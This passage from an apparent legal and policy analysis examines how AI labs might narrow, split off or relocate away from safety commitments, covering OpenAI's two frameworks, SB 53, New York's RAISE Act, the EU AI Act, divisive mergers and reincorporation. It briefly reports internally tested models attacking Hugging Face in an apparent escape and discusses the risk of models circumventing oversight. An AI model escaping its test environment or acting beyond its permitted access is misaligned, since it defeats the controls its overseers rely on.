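Most of these disputes are about when the public gets a model. Before that, a lab's own staff may use it for months to write code, run experiments or train its successor, and the lab can still say that it has not deployed anything. OpenAI now has two safety frameworks that treat this period differently: the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, which OpenAI names as its framework under SB 53.

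| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any deployment that might plausibly reach a new danger level | Models that meet the definitions in SB 53 or the EU AI Act |
| Internal use | Includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use | "In some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight |
| Highest cyber level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No express halt to development |
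| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and this is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group | Not named |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "a watered-down version" of the older one. That is right about internal use and halting development. The coalition's complaint about outside testing is weaker, because the older promise also leaves OpenAI to decide whether testing is needed. The newer document's additions include a risk category for large-scale manipulation of the public and a set of levels for loss of control over a model, although OpenAI describes most of those levels as exploratory.

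OpenAI describes its SB 53 framework as applying the relevant parts of its older Preparedness Framework to meet legal requirements. A company has a practical reason to keep a legal document short and cautious, since every extra promise in it could lead to a fine. But as a result, OpenAI's stronger promises are in the Preparedness Framework, which the attorney general can less easily enforce. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only there, it would not violate its SB 53 framework. The state could still sue if OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

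SB 53 covers more of the risks from internal use than OpenAI's framework does. The Act requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its framework internally only "with respect to" that one risk, and only in some cases. If an employee used an unreleased model to help design a pathogen, and the model behaved exactly as intended, the Act's wording would cover this but OpenAI's apparently would not.

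The July attack on Hugging Face also tested the older framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved, which OpenAI was using only internally, appeared to meet the definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical. The company was also preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and formally designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. As Not For Private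 Gain points out, OpenAI had still not updated the framework.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI had described new safeguards for Astra, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. Nothing in the framework expressly requires it to include such standards, so a series of blog posts might be enough. OpenAI had written that it would "expect to further update" the document before any model became Critical, which reads more like a forecast than a commitment. But the natural purpose of the promise was to have OpenAI choose its standards before it needed them. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised them instead, and the dates support that view.

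OpenAI has tightened its practices since then. In September it wrote that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and that it was working on a framework to codify this (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI does not seem to have published the promised new version of the Preparedness Framework, or a revision of the newer one.

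OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, which makes "internal deployment" another trigger term. It defines internal deployment as employees using a model "for practical work", and puts training and testing in the research stage. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, so a review before internal deployment would have come too late to stop them. OpenAI deals with this by training frontier models without live internet access and relying more on isolation and monitoring during research. But models gain broader access once OpenAI deploys them, so the protections still depend on how the company classifies what a model is doing.

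### How the law defines the same words

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab can't stay below the threshold by calling the last part of training something else. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

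New York's legislature passed a broader definition of deployment in June 2025 in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under the bill, a developer deployed a model by using it, even internally, for anything other than training or evaluating the model. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered smaller models trained on those models' answers, a method called distillation, if the smaller model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced most of the bill with provisions modelled on California's. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

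The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its capabilities. The main duties apply when a model is placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU, paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of business. Purely internal use generally doesn't count, unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice accept the same definitions but also agree to assess risks throughout a model's development.

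### One model under three definitions

Suppose Lab X trains a model, M. The main training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25. Together they total 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost $180 million. For four months, Lab X's engineers use M to write software. Lab X then offers M free to two million people in America and Europe as an "experimental preview". Finally, it distils M into a smaller model, M-mini, at a cost of $9 million. This takes 6 × 10^24 operations, including those M uses to generate the training answers.

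| Event | California | New York's bill of June 2025 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run ends at 8 × 10^25 | Not yet a frontier model | Not yet a frontier model | Presumed systemic risk; Lab X must notify the Commission |
| Engineers use M for four months | A frontier model, but not deployed | Deployed | Not on the market, unless the work is essential to a product for others |
| Free preview for two million people | Deployed, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate M | Deployed, with a similar exception | On the market |
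| Lab X releases M-mini | Not a frontier model | Covered | Below the presumption, though the Commission could designate it |

California's stricter duties apply to Lab X only if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. If it earned $400 million last year and its sister company Lab Y earned $200 million, the Act combines their revenue, so Lab X exceeds the threshold.

The word "experimental" would not be enough to exempt Lab X in California, but Lab X might try to use the exception for evaluation. It could say that it wanted two million people to try M so that it could learn from their complaints. Most companies learn from early users, so a court would have to decide whether learning was the primary purpose or a by-product of launching a product. Lab X would have a much stronger case if it ran a limited trial with 50 paid testers.

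M-mini shows the main weakness of counting operations. It used about a twentieth of the computing that went into M, yet it may have kept most of M's dangerous knowledge, because M had already done the compute-intensive learning. New York's original bill addressed this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also cover a model like M-mini, since it includes distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Frontier Governance Framework takes its scope from the two laws, so it would probably leave M-mini out.

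Fine-tuning by another company creates a different gap. Suppose Lab Z, which is unconnected to Lab X, licenses M and uses 2 × 10^25 operations to adapt it. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, Lab Z takes on a provider's duties for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original computing, or about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. Lab Z can therefore change M a great deal without taking on those duties, while Lab X keeps the duties for the original. The adapted model's total under California's Act would be 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but the Act doesn't make clear whether Lab Z becomes a frontier developer, since another company did most of the training.

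### What limits reinterpretation

The most direct remedy is to define a trigger by its effects. Lab X could promise that a model counts as deployed once anyone outside the team that trains and tests it can use it, or it can act on any system outside its test environment. This would cover the preview, the engineers' four months of use and an escape like the one that led to Hugging Face. It would be inconvenient, because the lab would need its safeguards in place before someone in finance could try the model. Lab X would soon want an exception for small internal trials, which would lead to disputes over what counts as small.

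Computing thresholds are easier to apply than capability tests, since a lab knows roughly how many operations it has used. But they go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. A promise could use both, with the threshold as an automatic trigger and a capability test for models below it, much as the EU does.

Even a good definition does little if the company alone applies it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer each work for a company that wants to release the model. An outside interpreter could help even without the power to stop a release. If Lab X had to ask one whether its preview counted as a deployment, and the interpreter published an answer that contradicted the lab's, the lab could still go ahead, but it could no longer claim that its reading was the obvious one.

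OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power an outsider should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that an outside evaluator could not block a deployment under the federal rules OpenAI proposed in June 2026. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. A government with that power would also have to decide what counts as a deployment, so the company's own reading would matter much less. Officials with little technical knowledge might delay harmless models, but that risk is a better argument for staffing the agency properly than for letting each lab interpret its own promises.

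Publishing reasons is less burdensome than either of these, and SB 53 already requires it when a developer materially amends its framework. A developer that only adopts a narrower reading has no such duty, so the Act makes it easier to reinterpret a framework quietly than to amend it openly. California could close this gap by requiring a developer to publish any reading that relieves it of a safeguard before relying on that reading. OpenAI would then have had to publish its view of the misalignment safeguards before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, while others could still object.

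## Can a company split or transfer itself and leave the duty behind?

A company can split in two and leave its promises with one company while moving its assets to the other. Creditors have challenged such splits for decades, sometimes with great success. But the law they relied on mostly protects people who are owed money, and the people a safety promise protects are usually owed nothing until a model has hurt them. No AI developer is known to have shed a safety duty through a divisive merger, in which one company legally divides into two or more. A simpler kind of transfer has already happened in AI, in which a large company hires a lab's staff and licenses its models while the lab's promises stay with the lab.

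### How the Texas two-step works

Texas has allowed companies to divide since 1989, by defining "merger" to include one company's division into several, as Egan (2022), in *Structuring Divisive Mergers*, explains. Companies facing mass injury claims have combined this with bankruptcy in a manoeuvre known as the Texas two-step:

1. The company converts into a Texas company, if it isn't one already.
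2. It adopts a plan that allocates its assets to one new company and its liabilities to another. The old company ceases to exist.
3. The company with the liabilities files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it. It asks the court to halt lawsuits against the rest of the group as well.
4. It offers the claimants a settlement that would end their claims against the whole group.

The new companies do not have to stay in Texas. UT Law CLE's *Texas Twists in M&A* describes a case in which both left the state after about four hours, one for Delaware and the other for North Carolina, where the bankruptcy precedents were more favourable.

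Texas's *Business Organizations Code* lets a company divide into several companies under a plan that allocates its assets and liabilities. The assets reach the new companies without "any transfer or assignment having occurred". Each new company owes only the liabilities that the plan assigns to it, unless the plan, another law or a contract provides otherwise. If the old company survives the division, it still owes whatever it owed before, so a planner who wants to avoid this has the old company cease to exist in the division. If the plan omits a liability, all the resulting companies owe it together.

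The rule that a division is not a transfer could defeat a carefully written safety promise. Suppose Lab X had promised never to transfer its model to anyone who had not adopted safeguard S. Lab X could divide into X1, which gets the promise, and X2, which gets the model, and argue that it had transferred nothing. Shearman & Sterling's *A Comparison of Divisive Merger Statutes in Delaware and Texas* (2018) points out that companies may use divisions in this way to avoid contractual limits on transfer.

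Delaware has had a similar statute for limited liability companies (LLCs) since 2018 and for limited partnerships since 2019, but it doesn't let corporations divide. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so they would first have to convert to another type of entity or reincorporate in another state. OpenAI OpCo LLC, which OpenAI makes responsible for complying with California's SB 53, could presumably divide without doing either if it was formed in Delaware.

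An outsider might also learn that a lab's Delaware LLC subsidiary had divided without learning which company took on its safety obligations. According to *Delaware Law Amended to Allow Limited Liability Companies to Divide Assets*, the LLC files a certificate with the state, but the plan showing which company got which duties is an internal document, and the LLC need not notify its creditors before or after the division.

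### Johnson & Johnson's three attempts

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) faced tens of thousands of claims that its talc powder had caused cancer. In October 2021 it split the subsidiary responsible for the powder. One of the resulting companies, LTL Management, received the talc liabilities and some funding but no operating business, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. J&J has tried three times to settle the claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy.

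| Filing | Sum offered | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL, October 2021 | $2 billion, in a trust | An appeals court ordered dismissal in January 2023 | LTL was not in financial distress |
| LTL, April 2023 | $8.9 billion over 25 years | A bankruptcy court dismissed the case in July 2023, and the appeals court agreed in 2024 | LTL was still not in financial distress |
| Red River Talc, September 2024 | About $9 billion | A bankruptcy court dismissed the case in March 2025 | A flawed vote, and releases for companies that were not bankrupt |

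The first case failed because J&J had promised LTL too much money. In a separate funding agreement, J&J had agreed to cover LTL's talc liabilities and bankruptcy costs up to roughly $61.5 billion, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Third Circuit Affirms Bankruptcy Court’s Order*. The bankruptcy judge let the case proceed because he thought it would give claimants a faster and fairer result than separate trials. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, reversed him. It called the funding agreement "an ATM disguised as a contract" and held that a company with that much financial backing did not belong in bankruptcy.

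LTL filed again within hours of the first dismissal, with less funding from J&J, but the courts found it still had enough.

J&J then moved to Texas and used a new subsidiary, Red River Talc. It proposed to settle about 90,000 claims and to release hundreds of related entities from liability, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *J&J Bankruptcy Filing Dismissed*. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 2024, in a case about the drug maker Purdue Pharma, that a bankruptcy plan can't release anyone who isn't bankrupt from claims without the claimants' consent. Red River argued that its plan was exempt because it would pay the claims in full. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected this argument, according to Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s Red River Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025). He also found irregularities in the vote on the plan, including too little time for thousands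 of claimants to respond, "all done to get to 75% at any cost". The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes him as saying that no single factor required dismissal but all of them together did.

If J&J gave LTL plenty of money, LTL would be too rich for bankruptcy, but if it gave LTL too little, the claimants could attack the division as a way of cheating them. Lab X would not face this dilemma, because it would have no reason to put X1 into bankruptcy. J&J needed a court to end thousands of claims for money, whereas Lab X only needs X2 to be free of the promise, which the division achieves on the first day. The courts dismissed all three of the J&J bankruptcy cases, but none of the dismissals rested on a finding that the division itself was invalid.

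### Bestwall's nine years in bankruptcy

Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, was the first company to try the two-step. In 2017 it moved its asbestos liabilities into a new company, Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina. Bestwall was still in bankruptcy almost nine years later.

North Carolina is in the Fourth Circuit, where courts are much more reluctant to dismiss a bankruptcy on the ground that the company behind it is solvent. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* describes a growing split between the Fourth and Third Circuits over whether a company must be in financial distress to file for bankruptcy. Bestwall's asbestos claimants asked the Fourth Circuit to dismiss the case and lost in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal on 1 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court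 Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026).

The Supreme Court's refusal to review the case is a weak endorsement of the two-step because it sets no precedent. Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Asked to Review Bestwall’s Texas Two-Step* reports that Bestwall itself told the justices that the Fourth Circuit had decided only a threshold question of jurisdiction and had expressly declined to judge the two-step. Still, Georgia-Pacific has been protected from asbestos trials for years without a ruling that it was entitled to that protection. Delay would help an AI developer even more. A model can become obsolete within a year or two of its first release, so if a court took nine years to restore a safety promise, nobody would still be using the model it covered.

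### What happened to Kerr-McGee

Kerr-McGee, an American oil company with a long history of polluting, separated its assets from its liabilities without using a divisive merger. It moved its oil and gas business into a new company that took the Kerr-McGee name, and renamed what was left Tronox. Tronox had a chemicals business and responsibility for contaminated sites across the country. Kerr-McGee completed the separation in 2006 as a spin-off, meaning that Tronox's shares went to outside stockholders. (Unilever later separated its ice cream business in a similar way, with very different disputes.)

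Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. The US government and a trust acting for Tronox's creditors sued Kerr-McGee and Anadarko, which had bought the oil business in 2006. In December 2013 a bankruptcy judge found that Kerr-McGee had arranged the separation to evade its debts, including the clean-up costs. He put the amount owed at up to $14.5 billion, according to Rappler. Anadarko settled for $5.15 billion, a little over a third of that. The EPA's *Settlement Documents* records that the money went to a trust for environmental and injury claimants. More than $4.4 billion of it was for the environment, according to the Justice Department's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*.

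This case is the best evidence that a split can fail to leave the duty behind even after the business has been sold. Anadarko had not designed the separation but still paid for it, which should worry anyone thinking of buying X2. But the claimants had advantages that the public wouldn't have against Lab X. The contamination already existed, the law already made Kerr-McGee pay for it, and the federal government was among the creditors. Even so, nearly eight years passed between the spin-off and the judgment.

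### Three doctrines that reach through a split

The judge in the Tronox case applied the law of fraudulent transfer, which lets creditors recover property that a debtor moved out of their reach. Creditors can win by proving either that the debtor meant to hinder or cheat them or, without any proof of intent, that it transferred property for much less than it was worth and was left unable to pay its debts.

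A division may be a fraudulent transfer even if the statute treats it as no transfer at all. Texas law addresses this only indirectly, by providing that its code does not abridge creditors' rights under existing laws. Delaware law is clearer, making every resulting company liable if a division is a fraudulent transfer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Lending to Delaware LLCs*.

Suppose Lab X has $40 billion in assets and owes $500 million to a cloud-computing supplier. The plan gives X1 the debt, the safety promise and $50 million in cash, and X2 gets everything else. Under the doctrine, the supplier can sue X2 for the missing $450 million and would very likely win. The court would undo the division only as far as necessary to pay the supplier. Once X2 pays, the case is over, and X2 releases the model without safeguard S.

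Lab X could avoid even this lawsuit by giving X1 $600 million. Every creditor could then be paid and nobody would lose money through the division, but the promise would still bind only a company without a model.

The other two doctrines apply to asset sales and make the buyer liable for the seller's obligations even if it never agreed to take them on. Under the de facto merger doctrine, a court treats a sale as a merger if it amounts to one. Courts look for the same owners before and after, the same staff and business, a seller that soon dissolves, and a buyer that takes over the debts needed to keep the business running. Mere continuation is narrower and applies when the buyer is really the seller under a new name. It usually requires the same owners and managers, and only one company remaining after the sale.

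Suppose Lab X sells its model to its sister company, Lab Y. Their shared parent and staff would support an argument for either doctrine. But if Lab X keeps an office, a few employees and its copy of the promise, Lab Y can point out that both companies still exist. A sceptical judge might disregard Lab X as an empty shell, but the law in some states would not allow that. In Texas, unless another statute expressly provides otherwise, someone who acquires a company's property is responsible only for the obligations they expressly assume, which leaves almost no room for a de facto merger.

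### Who would have a claim

All three doctrines apply only if Lab X already owed somebody something. Fraudulent transfer law protects creditors, whom it defines as people with a right to payment. The right can be disputed or depend on a future event, but it has to exist. A person who might die in an epidemic that Lab X's model helped to cause has no such right while the model's safeguards are still in place.

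| Person | Claim when Lab X divides | What they could probably get from X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier with an unpaid bill | Yes | Money |
| Customer whose contract requires safeguard S | Yes, against Lab X | Damages, or an order to keep S if a court will extend the contract to X2 |
| State with a court order requiring S | Yes | Compliance, if X2 knew of the order |
| Regulator, for an earlier breach of a statute | Yes | The unpaid penalty |
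| Person injured by an earlier model | Yes | Compensation |
| Member of the public who read the promise | Usually none | Nothing, unless X2's own conduct injures them |

The promise was meant to protect the person in the last row. Talc claimants were in a better position than that person even before they fell ill, because they had already used the powder and US bankruptcy courts can appoint a representative for people whose illness has not yet appeared. An AI developer's potential victims have not been exposed to anything yet, and nobody knows who they are.

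A court order is probably the strongest of these claims, because it can require the safeguard itself. US courts can generally enforce an order against people who knowingly help a party disobey it, and against a company that takes over the party's business with notice of the order. If California wins the order it is seeking against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, that order might bind a new company that takes over the work more reliably than the promises in the 2025 memorandum would.

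A contract with the right parties would protect the promise nearly as well. The Texas code lets a contract override the division plan, so Lab X could agree with a customer, an insurer or a government that every company resulting from a division would be bound by the promise.

Statutes give limited protection. If X2 counted as a large frontier developer, SB 53 would require it to have a framework, but X2 could write a new one without safeguard S because the Act doesn't require it to adopt Lab X's. X2 might also argue that it would not become a frontier developer until it began a large training run of its own, since Lab X had trained this model.

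A split does not protect X2 from the consequences of its own acts. If X2 releases the model and it injures people, they can sue X2 directly, and X2 has all the money. The split therefore leaves the prospect of compensation for future injuries roughly unchanged, but removes the duty to prevent them.

The two-step is probably not the most worrying way out. Dividing a company is expensive and attracts attention, so it would make sense mainly for a lab whose promise was protected by a veto that didn't mention divisions. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit can veto a sale of the company's material assets, but a division is arguably not a sale, so the nonprofit would have to rely on its other powers to block one.

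### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft took over most of what mattered at Inflection AI without buying the company. Inflection, founded two years earlier, had built its own large language models and a chatbot called Pi. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had earlier promised that DeepMind's patient data would stay separate from Google's.

*Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes the terms. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost all accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any claims over the hiring, and enlarged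 a line of credit. The published decision leaves out the sums, which press reports put at about $650 million.

Inflection stayed in business, with a new chief executive and a plan to sell AI to companies. It had lost so much expertise that Microsoft agreed to lend back some of Inflection's former engineers for a while.

None of the three doctrines would apply to a deal like this. Inflection received money for what it gave up, so a creditor would struggle to prove the deal was a fraudulent transfer. Inflection did not dissolve, and its shareholders did not become Microsoft shareholders through the deal, so the deal was neither a de facto merger nor a mere continuation. Inflection's employees were also free to resign. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had threatened to move to Microsoft too.

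In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. The commitments included having experts test powerful new models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting unreleased model weights. The signatories meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues, and no known term of the Microsoft deal cancelled Inflection's. But many of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, and the people who would have built such models at Inflection had left. In May 2024, two months after the deal, Inflection also signed the Seoul commitments. It is not known to have published the safety framework that signatories promised to publish by February 2025.

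The team was still covered by the same promises, in a sense, because Microsoft happened to have signed both sets of commitments itself and published a framework in time. If Microsoft had signed nothing, the same people could have gone on building the same kind of model without any public promise, while Inflection's signature stayed on both lists. Amazon and Google made similar licence-and-hire deals with the AI start-ups Adept and Character.AI later in 2024. Nothing ensures that the next buyer will have made the same promises as the seller.

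### Why the CMA called it a merger

Microsoft told the CMA that it had acquired only "bare assets". It argued that Inflection's employees had each resigned and accepted individual offers, and that it had not required a minimum number of them to join. It also said that Inflection still owned its products and could license its technology to anyone, and that the former Inflection staff were now working on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

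The CMA rejected this argument because British merger law applies to the substance of a deal rather than its legal form. The test is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise means the activities of a business, whichever company carries them on. The CMA concluded that AI technology goes out of date so quickly that a lab's team is the core of its business, and that acquiring the team with its know-how could by itself count as acquiring an enterprise. The licence strengthened the case. Microsoft had obtained a group with established projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of engineers separately.

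The CMA found that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger but cleared it on 4 September 2024, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users for its loss to significantly reduce competition. The merger finding applied only to competition law, so it did not make Microsoft answerable for Inflection's promises.

But the CMA's test would work well in a safety commitment. A lab could promise that its safeguards will bind anyone who carries on substantially the same AI development with its team and technology, whatever the form of the deal. That promise would not bind a company that hires the team unless the company also agreed to it. The lab's best opportunity to get that agreement is when it licenses its models. Employees can leave without permission, but the company needs the lab's consent to use the models, and the lab can withhold that consent until the company adopts the promise.

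## Does moving to another state or country shed the duty?

A developer that moves its legal home can loosen the duties its directors owe, but safety laws still apply wherever it offers its models. A company can separately move its state of incorporation (the state that issued its charter), its headquarters, and the places where it trains and offers models. In February 2024, Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink moved its incorporation to Nevada but kept its headquarters in Fremont, California, according to AP News' *Elon Musk's Neuralink moves legal home to Nevada* (2024).

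### What the state of incorporation controls

Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company, its directors and its stockholders. That law determines what duties directors owe, how stockholders vote and who can sue over a bad decision. Without the doctrine, directors of a company with offices in ten states could face ten conflicting sets of duties. The doctrine doesn't cover what the company owes outsiders, so an injured user or a regulator can still rely on another state's law.

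OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Bad faith includes making no real effort to monitor the company's main safety risk. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. A similar claim could presumably succeed against an AI lab's directors if they never asked about dangerous capabilities.

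Nevada protects directors more than Delaware does. Unless the company's articles provide otherwise, directors owe damages only for breaches that involve intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, so a claim like the one against Blue Bell's board would be harder to win. Texas changed its law in May 2025 so that a listed company can require stockholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 3% would be more than $25 billion of stock. In Delaware a single share is normally enough, except in suits over how a PBC's directors balance profit and public benefit, which have a special threshold.

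A promise can therefore lose force even if the company copies it word for word into a new charter. OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The California Attorney General (2025) describes this provision as consistent with a section of Delaware's corporation law. If the company converted to a Nevada corporation, its new charter could repeat the provision, but a director who neglected it would probably owe no damages.

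OpenAI's nonprofit may not be able to veto such a move. The company needs the nonprofit's consent for charter changes that disproportionately harm its Class N stock, but the company could argue that weaker duties affect every stockholder equally. The nonprofit could still replace the directors before they completed the move.

### TripAdvisor's move to Nevada

Delaware courts will rarely stop a company from leaving to get more lenient rules. In 2023 the boards of Tripadvisor, the travel website, and its parent company approved a move to Nevada after managers told them it would give directors more protection from lawsuits. The move passed because of shares controlled by Gregory Maffei, who controlled both companies. Only 5.4% of Tripadvisor's minority stockholders and 30.4% of the parent's voted for it.

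Two stockholders sued, arguing that Maffei and the directors were giving themselves a benefit that other stockholders would not share. A lower court let the case proceed under the "entire fairness" test, which would have made the defendants prove the move was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025) reversed that decision. The court applied the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to any decision with a rational business purpose. The stockholders had not pointed to any existing or threatened lawsuit that the move would weaken, or to any planned deal that would be easier in Nevada. The court thought protection from hypothetical future claims was too speculative to count as a material benefit.

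Suppose Lab X moves to Nevada two years before it trains a model near threshold T. Lawyers call this moving on a "clear day", and a judge would probably defer to the lab's board. If the lab moves just after stockholders threaten to sue over an unsafe release, its directors might have to prove the move was fair. In *No Exit Tax* (2025), the law firm Cleary Gottlieb advises boards to check for such threats and to document the benefits and drawbacks of moving. A well-advised lab could do both without much difficulty.

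The court added in a footnote that Delaware law might still govern directors who took steps towards a breach before the move and completed it afterwards. So a lab can't easily escape responsibility for what its directors have already done by moving, but moving can lower the standard for what they do next. The case also concerned only stockholders' rights. The people a safety promise protects have no vote on a move and usually no legal claim against it.

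### Leaving PBC status

A company's duties can also weaken without a move, because its home state can change the law. Delaware used to require approval from holders of two-thirds of the voting stock before a PBC could drop its status or rewrite its public benefit. Since 2020 a majority has been enough, unless the charter requires more.

OpenAI's nonprofit owns 26% of the company. If the nonprofit had only ordinary votes, it would have needed allies with a little over 7% of the stock to block such a change under the old rule, and would need allies with about 24% now. It doesn't depend on those votes, because the company can't change its mission without the nonprofit's consent, but a PBC without such a veto is less protected than before.

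Delaware also reduced directors' legal risk in 2020. By default, a director with no personal stake in a decision does not act in bad faith merely by balancing profit and public benefit badly, so stockholders will rarely win damages for it. In 2022 the state began letting companies convert directly into another state's company with a majority vote instead of every stockholder's consent. Making it easy to leave PBC status is reasonable in one respect, since more companies will try it if they know they can leave. But it also makes the label a poor guide to the duties a company will have in five years.

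Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada, so it never had to leave Delaware. According to The Decoder, xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, and was required to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that these obligations ended when xAI gave up the status. Critics said the company had never published the reports.

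Incorporating in Nevada didn't protect xAI from other states' laws on its products. In January 2026 California's attorney general investigated sexualised images that people had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and demanded that the company stop the practice. He could do this because the alleged harm involved people in California.

### Laws that follow the product

AI safety statutes mostly depend on where a developer works or offers its models. Three of them set their reach differently:

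| Law | What brings a developer within reach | What Lab X would have to give up to leave |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The Act doesn't specify a place; the clearest links are offering a model to Californians and developing one in the state | Customers and development work in California |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature wrote it for models developed, deployed or operating, wholly or partly, in New York | Customers and any operations in New York |
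| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based | The European market, including sales through partners |

SB 53 does not say where it applies, so its reach is open to argument. Courts usually presume that a state legislature means to regulate conduct connected to the state. A lab that offers a model to Californians is clearly connected to California. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were outside the state. A Texan lab that used a model only in its own Texan offices would have a better argument that the law does not cover it, since it would be selling nothing in California.

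The EU AI Act avoids much of this uncertainty by applying expressly to developers outside the EU. Most of them must appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The Act also covers some foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so a company can't escape the Act simply by running the software on a server outside the EU.

Suppose Lab X earns $20 billion a year, half of it in the United States and a fifth in the EU. If its American sales are spread across the states in proportion to their economies, roughly 14% of them, or $1.4 billion, come from California. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so leaving California would save money only if Lab X faced more than about 1,400 maximum penalties a year. Leaving the EU would cost it $4 billion a year in sales, while the maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose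 models is generally 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million. Lab X has little reason to leave either market, but a fine alone might not persuade it to comply. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would cost Lab X the same sales as leaving.

Companies sometimes withdraw from a market, usually temporarily or for only some products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and restored access after adding privacy information and age checks. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024 because of uncertainty over European rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

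### Charities have two supervisors

OpenAI's nonprofit answers to Delaware, where it is incorporated, and to California, where it does business and holds assets. It registered to do business in California in January 2016 and joined the attorney general's registry of charities in 2017, according to a petition that the San Francisco Foundation published in April 2025.

The two states' laws can conflict. Under the internal affairs doctrine, if a charity's decision to restructure is an internal affair, Delaware law governs the directors' duties even when California's attorney general brings the case. The petition disputed that the doctrine applied. In a footnote to its letter of 15 May 2025 to the attorney general, OpenAI (2025) listed the question among the legal arguments it had not addressed in detail. The October 2025 memorandum leaves the general question open. It refers to the directors'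 duties under Delaware law but sends disputes about its own terms to a San Francisco court, so a Californian judge could end up deciding what Delaware law requires.

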